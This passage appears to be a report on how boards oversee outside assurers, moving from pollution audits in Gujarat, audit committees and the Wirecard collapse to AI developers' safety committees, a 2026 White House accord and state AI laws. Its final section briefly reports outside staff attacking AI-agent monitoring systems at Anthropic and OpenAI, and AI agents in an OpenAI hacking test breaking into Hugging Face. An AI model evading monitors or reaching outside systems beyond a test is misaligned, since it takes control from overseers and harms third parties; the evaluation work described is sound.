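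Track records help much less with rare disasters. Suppose a careful engineer approves only dams with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each year, and a careless one approves dams with a 1 in 1,000 chance. Each approved 20 dams 10 years ago, which makes 200 dam-years. The chance that none has failed is 0.9999²⁰⁰, about 98%, for the careful engineer, and 0.999²⁰⁰, about 82%, for the careless one. If a committee thinks an engineer is equally likely to be either, learning that none of his dams has failed should raise its estimate of the chance that he is careful only from 50% to about 54%.

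Directors would learn more about an adviser from smaller, more frequent events. They can ask how often he has told a client something unwelcome, speak to those clients, and check whether inspectors or later reviewers confirmed his findings. Agreement among experts is stronger evidence if they worked separately than if one started from another's calculations. The adviser's financial interests are easier to check because the company can list every payment it has made to him.

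Judging an adviser is easier than doing the adviser's work, but it takes some knowledge and several hours that the committee must find among its other subjects. A safety committee at an AI developer would need those hours too. Committees also tend to choose advisers after an accident or a bad report, when the committees are busiest. A committee that chooses one in a quiet year can test the adviser on a small question whose answer it already knows, such as whether a valve that inspectors have just failed is safe to use.

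## Does putting a committee in charge make the assurance better?

Lawmakers gave audit committees power over auditors because they expected this to improve audits. The effect is hard to test because regulators don't assign committees to companies at random. The best evidence on outside assurers comes from an experiment in India that changed who chose and paid them, but it didn't involve board committees. Studies of audit committees address the question more directly, but they can't separate the effect of a committee from the effects of other differences between companies.

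### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat is an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 its highest-polluting plants have had to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The auditor visits in three seasons and measures the plant's wastewater and chimney smoke.

The scheme had safeguards much like those in financial auditing. A firm could audit the same plant for only three years in a row, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their licence. But the plants still chose and paid their auditors. Plants could buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the samples, so some auditors probably did not take them all.

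Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They studied 473 small and medium-sized plants, mostly textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat, and randomly put about half of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010.

| | Existing system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
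| Who paid | The plant, about $480 on average | A central fund, $900 on average |
| Re-checks | Almost none | Engineering colleges re-measured 20% of readings without warning the plant |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, $700 to $1,050 per audit, depending on how closely the auditor's readings matched the re-checks |

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also re-checked some plants under the old rules, whose auditors had not expected it. This let the researchers compare auditors' honesty under both systems.

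Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for dust in chimney smoke, but the re-checks showed that 59% did. Some 73% of the auditors' dust readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. Auditors seem to have written down figures that would pass without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of their readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

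The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some misreporting continued, since 39% of auditors' dust readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the re-checks. Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants it was assigned to than at plants that hired it. The change therefore came from the rules, not from the trial attracting more honest firms.

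About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also had lower average pollution than the other plants, by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, gives the reduction as 28%. The improvement was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, which shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings.

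The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the pollution cuts. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over 10 times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Plants that were slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. A safety committee that receives accurate findings and demands nothing of managers would probably get a similar result.

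### What the experiment can and cannot tell a board

The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes work best together. An auditor could accept a higher fee and still invent the readings if nobody checked them. With re-checks alone, the plant could still hire the most lenient firm the next year. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of sampling.

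There is some evidence on two of the parts, the accuracy bonus and the surprise re-checks. Reported pollution at plants in the new system fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. Auditors working under the old rules also became more accurate after a surprise re-check at one of their plants. Both results are less reliable than the main ones, because the researchers did not randomise when the bonus began and call the evidence on re-checks tentative.

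A dust reading is also easier to re-check than an accounting estimate or a judgement about a dam's strength. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may suit financial audits, because a new auditor has to learn the company's books. They followed the plants for only two years, and warn that re-checkers could eventually collude with auditors. They roughly estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits, mostly from cleaner air and water, but say the figures depend on strong assumptions.

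The regulator approved a version of the new system in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funds studies of development programmes. Software now assigns the auditors, plants pay a fixed fee, and academic auditors re-check the work. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* describes the new rules as part of what the trial tested and does not list the accuracy bonus among those rules.

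### Do committees protect auditors who give bad news?

An auditor that doubts a company can survive the next year must include a going-concern warning in its public report. The warning can frighten lenders and customers, so managers may want to replace the auditor that gave it, which a good committee should prevent.

Carcello and Neal (2000), in *Audit committee composition and auditor reporting*, studied companies in financial distress in 1994. Auditors were less likely to give a going-concern warning when more committee members had ties to the company. Carcello and Neal (2003), in *Audit committee characteristics and auditor dismissals following new going-concern reports*, studied auditor dismissals after new going-concern warnings from 1988 to 1999. Committees protected auditors from dismissal more effectively when they had more independent members, more experience of corporate governance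 and smaller shareholdings in the company.

These findings are what supporters of independent committees would predict, but better-run companies may simply have better committees. Suppose there are 100 well-run companies and 100 badly run ones, and that all of them receive a going-concern warning. Well-run companies dismiss 10% of their auditors afterwards and badly run ones dismiss 30%, whatever their committees do. If 80 of the well-run companies and 20 of the badly run ones have independent committees, the results would be:

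- With an independent committee: 8 + 6 = 14 dismissals among 100 companies.
- Without one: 2 + 24 = 26 dismissals among 100 companies.

The committees in this example have no effect, but companies that have them dismiss about half as many auditors as companies without them. Researchers can adjust for size, debt and profits, but they can't easily measure how honest the managers are. Careful directors may also refuse to join the board of a company they distrust, which would make committees look more effective than they are.

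The later study *Audit Committee Accounting Expertise and Audit Quality* found no significant link between a committee's accounting expertise and either going-concern warnings or the dismissal of auditors who gave them. It contrasts this result with earlier research. After Sarbanes-Oxley required listed companies to have independent committees, committees differed less from one another, so any effect would be harder to detect. In addition, Carcello and Neal's main findings were about independence, not accounting expertise.

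### Do managers still choose the auditor?

Studies of how companies choose auditors suggest that managers kept much of their influence after Sarbanes-Oxley, which gave the decision to the audit committee. *How Do Regulatory Reforms to Enhance Auditor Independence Work in Practice?* (Fiolleau, Hoang and colleagues, 2013) follows one company as it invited firms to bid for its audit. The competition was real, since the company changed audit firms. But the bidders tried to show how responsive they would be to the managers they would have to check, and the committee left the choice to those managers.

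One company can't show how common this problem is. In 2015, Dan Dhaliwal and three co-authors looked for it in a much larger group of American companies. They found that after Sarbanes-Oxley, companies still tended to choose audit firms that had earlier ties to their executives, and they found signs of weaker independence afterwards. This study is also observational, and executives may choose a firm they know well because they sincerely believe it does good work.

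In committee members' accounts, managers play a smaller but still important part. According to Tapestry Networks' *The audit tender process* (2024), which draws on a network of audit committee chairs, the committee has authority over the tender, but managers help write the invitation to bid and the criteria for judging the bids, and they supply the data that bidders need. In the ammonia company's tender, a different weight for price would have changed the winner, so a finance director who drafts the criteria may in effect choose the auditor.

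### What inspectors find in audits that committees oversee

In 2024, PCAOB inspectors found serious deficiencies in 39% of the audits they examined, compared with 46% in 2023 and 40% in 2022. The rate for the four largest firms was 20% in 2024, down from 26% in 2023.

A deficiency in this count means the audit firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion on the accounts or on the controls. It does not mean the accounts were wrong, and the company usually does not have to correct them. Inspectors favour risky audits and review only parts of each one, and the mix of companies changes each year, so a fall of seven points may not mean that auditors improved by that much.

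Almost all the listed companies that the four largest firms audit in America have an independent committee in charge of the auditor. The figures therefore show that a committee does not guarantee a thorough audit, but they do not show how many more audits would fail without one. Committees also read reports and question partners, so they see little of the evidence that inspectors examine in the auditor's working papers.

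Committees in Europe also receive incomplete reports. The *Study on the Audit Directive*, a review of the EU's audit reforms, found that auditors' special reports to audit committees mostly met the rules, but about two-thirds had at least one deficiency. A committee can check for most of these deficiencies itself by comparing the report with the list in Article 11.

### Wirecard

Wirecard, a company near Munich, processed card payments for online shops. In September 2018 it joined the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies, with a market value of more than €20 billion. EY, one of the four largest accounting firms, had audited it since 2009 and given it clean opinions. Wirecard's supervisory board did not set up an audit committee until 2019. German law did not require one at the time, although the national governance code recommended it.

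Much of Wirecard's reported profit came from outside companies in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines. These companies supposedly processed payments for Wirecard in places where it had no licence. Wirecard's share of the money supposedly went into bank accounts that trustees held for it.

In January 2019 the *Financial Times* reported suspicions of forged contracts at Wirecard's Singapore office. BaFin, the German financial regulator, banned investors from betting against the shares for two months and filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists. That October the newspaper published internal documents suggesting that some of the customers behind Wirecard's profits did not exist. Within a week, the company's supervisory board hired a second accounting firm, KPMG, to investigate, while EY remained the auditor.

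KPMG's investigation took six months. On 22 April 2020, before it was finished, Wirecard told investors that KPMG had found no evidence of manipulated accounts. In its report, published on 28 April, KPMG said it could not establish whether the revenue from the outside companies in 2016 to 2018 was real, or verify about €1 billion in the trustee accounts. Wirecard had supplied some documents late and others not at all, and the outside companies had not cooperated. KPMG did not accuse anyone of fraud, but Wirecard's shares fell by about a quarter the day the report came out.

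EY was then auditing the 2019 accounts. By then the trustee accounts supposedly held €1.9 billion, about a quarter of Wirecard's total assets, at two banks in the Philippines. When EY contacted the banks, they replied that the documents supporting these balances were false. On 18 June Wirecard announced that EY could not confirm the money existed. The chief executive, Markus Braun, resigned the next day, and on 25 June Wirecard became the first DAX company to file for insolvency. Braun went on trial for fraud in December 2022 and denied the charges.

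The *Financial Times* later reported that from 2016 to 2018 EY did not ask the Singapore bank that supposedly held the money to confirm the balances directly, and relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard. In 2021 Germany changed its law to require listed companies to have an audit committee and to change audit firms at least every 10 years. In 2023 the German audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies.

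Wirecard's lack of an audit committee may not explain the failure, since Enron had one and failed in much the same way. EY's basic mistake was to accept evidence that had passed through the client's hands, and a committee would have caught it only by asking how EY knew the money was there. Thomas Eichelmann, an experienced finance executive, joined Wirecard's board in 2019 and chaired its new audit committee. This may have made the board more willing to bring in KPMG, but the documents published by the Financial Times and pressure from investors explain that decision at least as well.

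KPMG had advantages over EY. It had no earlier opinions on these accounts to defend, it knew from the newspaper which transactions to examine, and investors were waiting for its report. Wirecard's managers could delay the work and describe it favourably in advance, but they could not keep KPMG's doubts out of the published report.

### Selection, payment, re-checks and publication

Independent re-checks have the best support. They were part of the package in Gujarat, and research on financial auditing also supports them. According to *Insights into auditor public oversight boards*, the weight of the evidence suggests that regulators' inspections, mainly the PCAOB's, improve audit quality, although the inspection model has strong critics. In 2016 Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, some in countries that let PCAOB inspectors in and others in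 countries that kept them out. Those open to inspection gave more going-concern warnings and reported more material weaknesses.

A committee can arrange re-checks without a regulator. Suppose an engineering firm reports on 40 valves at the ammonia company, and the committee pays a second firm to retest 8 of them, the same 20% rate as in Gujarat. If the first firm invented 3 of its results, the retest would cover at least one of those valves about half the time. If it invented 10, the chance would rise to 92%. The second firm should pick the valves at random, and the site's managers should not know in advance which ones it will test.

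The case for taking the choice of assurer away from managers is also fairly strong. The evidence from Gujarat supports it, and the declaration at Brumadinho and the softened consultants' reports in New York show what can happen when the client keeps control. But the Gujarat system took the choice away from the company altogether. The evidence that moving the choice from managers to directors of the same company helps comes mostly from observational studies like Carcello and Neal's, and Fiolleau and colleagues show that a committee can hand the choice back to managers. A committee could come closer to the Gujarat system by approving several qualified firms and drawing one by lot, although the company would still decide which firms were on the list.

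Payment is harder to separate from selection, because whoever chooses the assurer usually also pays it. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 comparison by Strobl and Xia of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. A committee can't stop the company's money from reaching the assurer, but it can fix the fee before the work starts, make sure the fee covers the testing, and limit what else the assurer sells to the company.

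The evidence on publishing findings is the thinnest. In Gujarat the auditors sent their reports to the plant and the regulator, and pollution fell where the regulator was likely to punish it, so an assurer's findings can change behaviour without being published if someone with power over the company receives them. At Wirecard the regulator had sided with the company, and the doubts reached investors through a newspaper and then through KPMG's report. A committee that commissions a review would benefit from deciding who will publish the findings, and who will write the published account, before anyone knows what the findings are.

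## Which board committees oversee AI safety, and what powers do they have?

In September 2026 six American technology companies made a voluntary, one-page promise to follow the model of financial auditing. Outside experts would check their safety controls, and independent directors would receive the findings. Two of the companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, already assign AI safety to a named board committee, but the committees have different powers and both companies have unusual ownership structures.

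### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. An executive order issued that day told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, according to Kumari. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

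The accord applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces most of its wording. Each company commits to four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems.
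2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board oversees, and receives reports from, the teams that run the controls and the internal and external auditors. It also ensures that the company fixes the problems they identify.

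The companies also agreed to meet to write common standards.

The third layer checks controls, like the auditor's opinion under section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It does not test the model itself, for example to see whether the model can help someone break into a bank's network. The company also decides what "as intended" means. If the ammonia company's programme covered only half its valves, an outside engineer could truthfully report that the programme worked as intended. The committee would have to ask separately whether the programme covered the right things.

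The fourth layer gives directors less power over the safety auditor than Rule 10A-3 gives an audit committee over the financial auditor, which the committee hires directly. Under the accord, the company works with an auditor and the committee oversees the reports. Managers could choose the auditor, agree the scope and negotiate the fee without breaching the accord's wording.

The accord does not define an independent auditor or specify what qualifications auditors need or which methods they should use, according to the National Law Review. It does not require anyone to publish audit results. It also does not specify how the committee should operate or what it must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. A committee could receive a report that a model's safeguards had failed, ask managers for a plan and let the model stay on sale while they wrote it.

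No agency enforces the accord and there is no penalty for breaching it, although Trump called it "morally binding". It could still have some indirect legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against companies that mislead customers, and investors can sue over false statements that affect the price of a listed company's shares. A company that advertised its outside audits but never commissioned any would therefore take a legal risk. The accord also leaves room for binding rules. According to its text, over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

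### OpenAI's committee and its power to halt a release

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. Altman left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. Kolter can read a technical evaluation without help, which few directors on safety committees in other industries could do.

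The committee's strongest power is to halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. It can also require changes to safety procedures. The power to halt a release dates from October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the change, and OpenAI accepted conditions from both. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the memorandum with California. The committee belongs to the Foundation, which can appoint and remove every director of the company although it owns only 26% of the shares.

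That last point lets the committee disagree with the thresholds as well as with how managers applied them. OpenAI also agreed that its directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety and security questions. This is stricter than the ordinary law on public benefit corporations, which tells directors to balance the two.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The board committee can overrule the decision, which otherwise stands.

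A committee's power to halt a release is weaker in practice than a power to approve it, because directors with other jobs are more likely to let something through than to approve it without reading it. Suppose the advisory group reports on Monday that a new model needs stronger protection against misuse, but on Wednesday the chief executive decides that the existing protection is good enough for a release on Friday. If the committee can only halt releases, the model goes out unless the committee steps in within two days. If the rules required the committee's approval, the company would have to wait until the members had read the report.

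How well a committee can use its power to halt work also depends on what it is told. Blue Bell's directors had the authority to stop ice cream production, but nobody told them about the listeria. OpenAI's committee would be better able to use its power if outside evaluators sent it their reports directly, at the same time as staff.

The committee is only partly independent of the business. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that it was "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits" in that position. Kolter sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Aprill thought the arrangement was stronger than earlier proposals,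 which would have left the non-profit mainly handing out grants. But she said outsiders could hardly judge how well it worked because the company has to publish so little.

A board's formal powers do not guarantee that its decisions will last. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. After employees revolted and investors applied pressure, he returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left. A later independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety. Halting one release is a much smaller step than dismissing a chief executive and might provoke less resistance. But the employees and investors who reversed the 2023 decision would also lose money if the committee held back a valuable model for long.

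### Anthropic's committee, trust and founders

The board of Anthropic, which sells the Claude models, has a safety and risk committee of two people. They are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carried a Reuters report on the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing. The shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Narasimhan trained as a doctor and ran drug development at Novartis, so he knows an industry in which a regulator decides whether a product is safe enough to sell. Neither man has made his career in AI research, and a committee of two has little room for absences or disagreement.

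A board can usually change a committee's members or charter, so the committee's strength depends on who controls the board. At Anthropic the votes are divided among five classes of shares, which NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* sets out:

| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
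| A | Public investors | One vote per share |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Generally none |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has places for five trustees who have no financial stake in the company. According to Stokel-Walker, it chooses four of the seven directors, and the founders' votes control the other three seats. Zvi Mowshowitz warns in the newsletter thezvi that one of the trust's four board seats is less straightforward than the rest. If the trust lost that seat, it would no longer choose a majority of the board.

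The founders hold their 50.1% through a single Class F share. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, and the majority directs the whole share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. While all seven remain, any four can direct the founders' 50.1% in every general shareholder vote, even if every public investor votes the other way. The seven include the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president, Daniela Amodei, who also chairs the board, so two executives help elect some of the directors who oversee them.

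The trust is the main counterweight to shareholders' influence over the board. When Anthropic first described it, in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company said that ordinary corporate law pushes directors to favour shareholders because only shareholders can elect, remove and sue them. The trust gives most of the directors someone else to answer to. It cannot dismiss the chief executive, but it can replace the directors who have that power.

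The trust's original terms also let the trustees ask the company for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) by John Morley, David Berger and Amy Simmerman, the lawyers who helped design the trust. The company can refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting customers' secrets or avoiding clearly unreasonable expense. A trustee who doubted what the board had heard about a model could use this right to ask for the outside evaluator's report.

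Several features limit the trust's independence. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and under the 2023 terms the trustees choose their successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Trustees serve one-year terms. A large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz reports that after the listing, the founders can overrule the trust if they act together with the employees, whose Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity.

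The trust's members have also changed. Its first trustees included Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Anthropic has since announced the appointments of Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead California's working group on frontier AI models. The chair, Neil Buddy Shah, comes from global health. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees with these backgrounds could probably tell whether a board was asking hard questions, but might need help judging the quality of an evaluation.

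Because a single shareholder, the trust, elects most of the directors, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which does not need an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee, KSL reports. The exemption does not cover the audit committee, so Anthropic's financial auditor still answers to independent directors, while the company can choose its own safety evaluator.

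Listing has made it easier for investors to act as an outside check on Anthropic by suing over how it balances profit and its public purpose. They can now sue if they together own $2 million of shares. Shareholders of an unlisted company need 2%, which would be $30 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL reported before the listing.

### Who decides whether Claude is released?

For several years, Anthropic's executives decided whether to release models. Under the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the safeguards were sufficient. If they decided to go ahead, they had to share the decision and the evidence for it with the board and the trust. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, and the version in force from July 2026, Anthropic's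 *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has separate sections on governance and on choosing external reviewers.

Readers disagree about how clearly the prospectus settles the matter. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen an explicit requirement to defer to the board. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, interprets the filing as showing who can pause a release, and suggests that investors test whether that authority would hold if the company missed a revenue target.

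Sharma's test is useful for any of these companies. Halting a late or unpopular model costs a company little, so a committee shows real power by stopping a model that customers are waiting for, in a quarter when the company needs the money. The prospectus warns investors that Anthropic may delay or abandon opportunities for its public purpose, even if that hurts shareholders in the near term. The warning protects the company if investors later complain about a pause, but it does not require anyone to order one.

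### Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI

The other four signatories are large businesses with many products besides frontier models, and their boards have mostly treated AI as part of general risk oversight.

Google belongs to Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of the votes. In 2024 a shareholder proposed writing AI oversight into the charter of Alphabet's audit and compliance committee, but the board opposed the proposal and it failed. In 2025 Alphabet agreed to create a separate board committee for risk and compliance as part of a settlement with shareholders over antitrust violations. That committee would be well suited to receive the accord's reports, since its purpose is already to follow up on compliance failures. Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, has relied on councils of senior staff to review dangerous capabilities. These councils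 belong to the accord's first two layers, because their members work for the people whose products they review.

Meta has more experience than any other signatory with a board committee that receives an outside assessor's findings. Its 2019 settlement with the FTC over privacy violations, which also cost the company $5 billion, required it to create an independent privacy committee of directors. An independent nominating committee picks the members, and a simple majority of the voting power cannot remove them. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive and board chair, therefore cannot dismiss them alone, although he holds about 60% of the votes. An outside assessor reports to the committee every quarter. The FTC can approve or remove the assessor, who must gather evidence directly rather than rely mainly on managers' statements.

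An AI safety committee could copy almost all of these terms. The order specifies several things that the accord leaves open, including who approves the assessor, how often the assessor reports and what counts as evidence. The arrangement did not make Meta's privacy controls sound, but it let the FTC learn about their flaws. In 2023 the agency said that the assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in Meta's privacy programme, and it proposed tighter restrictions on the company.

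Without such an order, shareholders have had little effect on Meta. In August 2026 the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Meta had for years resisted shareholder activists who raised the subject at annual meetings, where their proposals could not pass without Zuckerberg's votes.

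Nvidia makes most of its money from chips that other companies use to train their models, although it also releases its own models. Its board has traditionally had three committees, for audit, pay and nominations, so an AI safety committee would be new. Nvidia is the only one of the six companies whose ordinary shareholders, with one vote per share, elect the whole board, so investors could replace directors who ignored an evaluator's report.

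xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, dropped its status as a public benefit corporation in 2024 and became part of his rocket company, SpaceX, in early 2026. SpaceX has since listed its shares, and The Straits Times reports that the listing concentrated power with Musk. As a listed company it needs an independent audit committee for its accounts. Oversight of xAI's models would fall to directors who also have to watch over rocket launches and a satellite network, both of which can hurt outsiders in ways that are easier to picture. SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024, so the Delaware cases on directors' duty of oversight do not bind the courts that would judge its board.

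### The committees compared

The table sets the accord's minimum and the two dedicated committees beside an audit committee under Rule 10A-3.

| | The accord | OpenAI | Anthropic | Audit committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Directors; number not specified | Zico Kolter (chair) and other Foundation directors | Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell | Independent directors only |
| Independence | "Independent", undefined | The chair does not sit on the company's board | Neither member is an Anthropic executive; the trust elects most of the board | Defined by law, with a ban on consulting fees |
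| Who hires the outside assurer | The company | The company | The company | The committee |
| Power to stop a release | Not mentioned | Yes, even if the model meets the company's thresholds | Accounts of the prospectus differ | None over products |
| Publication | Not required | The company publishes its safety policy and test results | The company publishes its safety policy and risk reports, with redactions | The company publishes the auditor's opinion |

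OpenAI's committee can stop a product release, which no audit committee can do. An audit committee, however, can change the auditor, so it controls who gives it information. The two powers work best together. A committee that can halt a release but relies on managers to choose the evaluator may never receive the finding that would justify a halt. A committee that can only choose the evaluator has to persuade the chief executive to halt the release.

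In each case, the company rather than the committee has the duty to publish. Investors read an auditor's opinion in the auditor's own words, but a company's staff usually write the description of outside tests of its models. Staff could soften the findings, as PwC agreed to do in its report for Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ.

### What the law asks of AI companies' boards

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn more than $500 million a year. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. It must cover how they use third parties to assess those risks and which internal governance practices ensure staff follow the framework. When they release a new model, they must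 disclose how much outside evaluators were involved.

SB 53 requires a company to describe its governance but lets it choose what to describe. A company with no board committee on AI safety could comply by explaining that a group of executives does the job. An earlier draft would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed the requirement before passing the bill. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. A developer that writes its committee's powers into the framework would give the state a way to enforce them. That is a reason to include them, but it may also lead some companies to prefer vague wording.

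New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows the California model after amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated. Like California's law, it requires developers to publish a framework, and it gives them 72 hours to report a serious safety incident. It creates an oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, which has penalised consultants for softening reports on banks, but it does not let the department choose AI companies' evaluators.

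The European Union comes closest to prescribing how boards should oversee AI safety. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm. The act's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can comply. Under the code's safety chapter, a company should assign oversight of these risks to a committee of its supervisory board, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body. That body should also receive internal and, where appropriate, external assurance about the company's risk management. Under the code, independent outside evaluators should also test the most capable models, with some exceptions.

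The code is structured much like the accord but has more legal weight. A company can follow it to show compliance with the AI Act, which the European Commission can enforce with fines, while a company that refuses has to show compliance some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Meta promised the White House a version of the oversight it had declined to promise the EU, perhaps because the accord says much less about how to carry out that oversight.

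Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with AI auditors and certifiers. Early versions of SB 813 would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers, giving certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over injuries. This would have given boards a financial reason to seek an outside check. But unless the state policed the certifiers strictly, developers could have chosen the most lenient of several competing certifiers, as Gujarat's factories did with their pollution auditors. The 2025 text of AB 1405 addressed part of that problem. It required AI auditors to enrol with the state and restricted their ability to take jobs at companies they had audited, much as section 206 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act does for accountants.

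Neither bill mainly targeted directors. Sarbanes-Oxley regulated both auditors and board committees. Regulating only AI auditors would leave managers free to choose among them, while regulating only committees would leave directors choosing among auditors held to no minimum standard.

Federal proposals have mostly taken a different approach. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to submit advanced models to a Department of Energy testing programme before release. The government would choose the tests, so a board committee would have no more control over the testing than a bank's directors have over resident examiners. In December 2025 President Trump ordered his advisers to draft legislation that would override conflicting state AI laws. The resulting White House framework (2026) was still a proposal in July. If Congress did override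 the state laws without replacing them, companies would no longer be legally required to publish their frameworks, and oversight would depend more on the accord.

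## On what terms do outside evaluators work inside AI companies?

American law does not specify which outsiders an AI developer must admit, what it must show them or what it must let them publish. California requires large developers to disclose how much they involved outside evaluators. Each developer still settles the terms with the evaluators it picks, and those terms limit what directors and the public can learn.

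### What evaluators do

Much of the published work comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It tests models before release, and METR's *Updates* lists summaries of such tests for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. It also tests developers' defences. In early 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. Later that year, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities.

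A second job is reviewing a developer's risk report, in which the company describes the dangers of its models and argues that those dangers are acceptable. The reviewer reads the report alongside unpublished evidence and gives its own opinion. Evaluators also investigate incidents. After AI agents in an OpenAI hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, METR examined how the agents had reasoned and worked together, and published its findings in August 2026.

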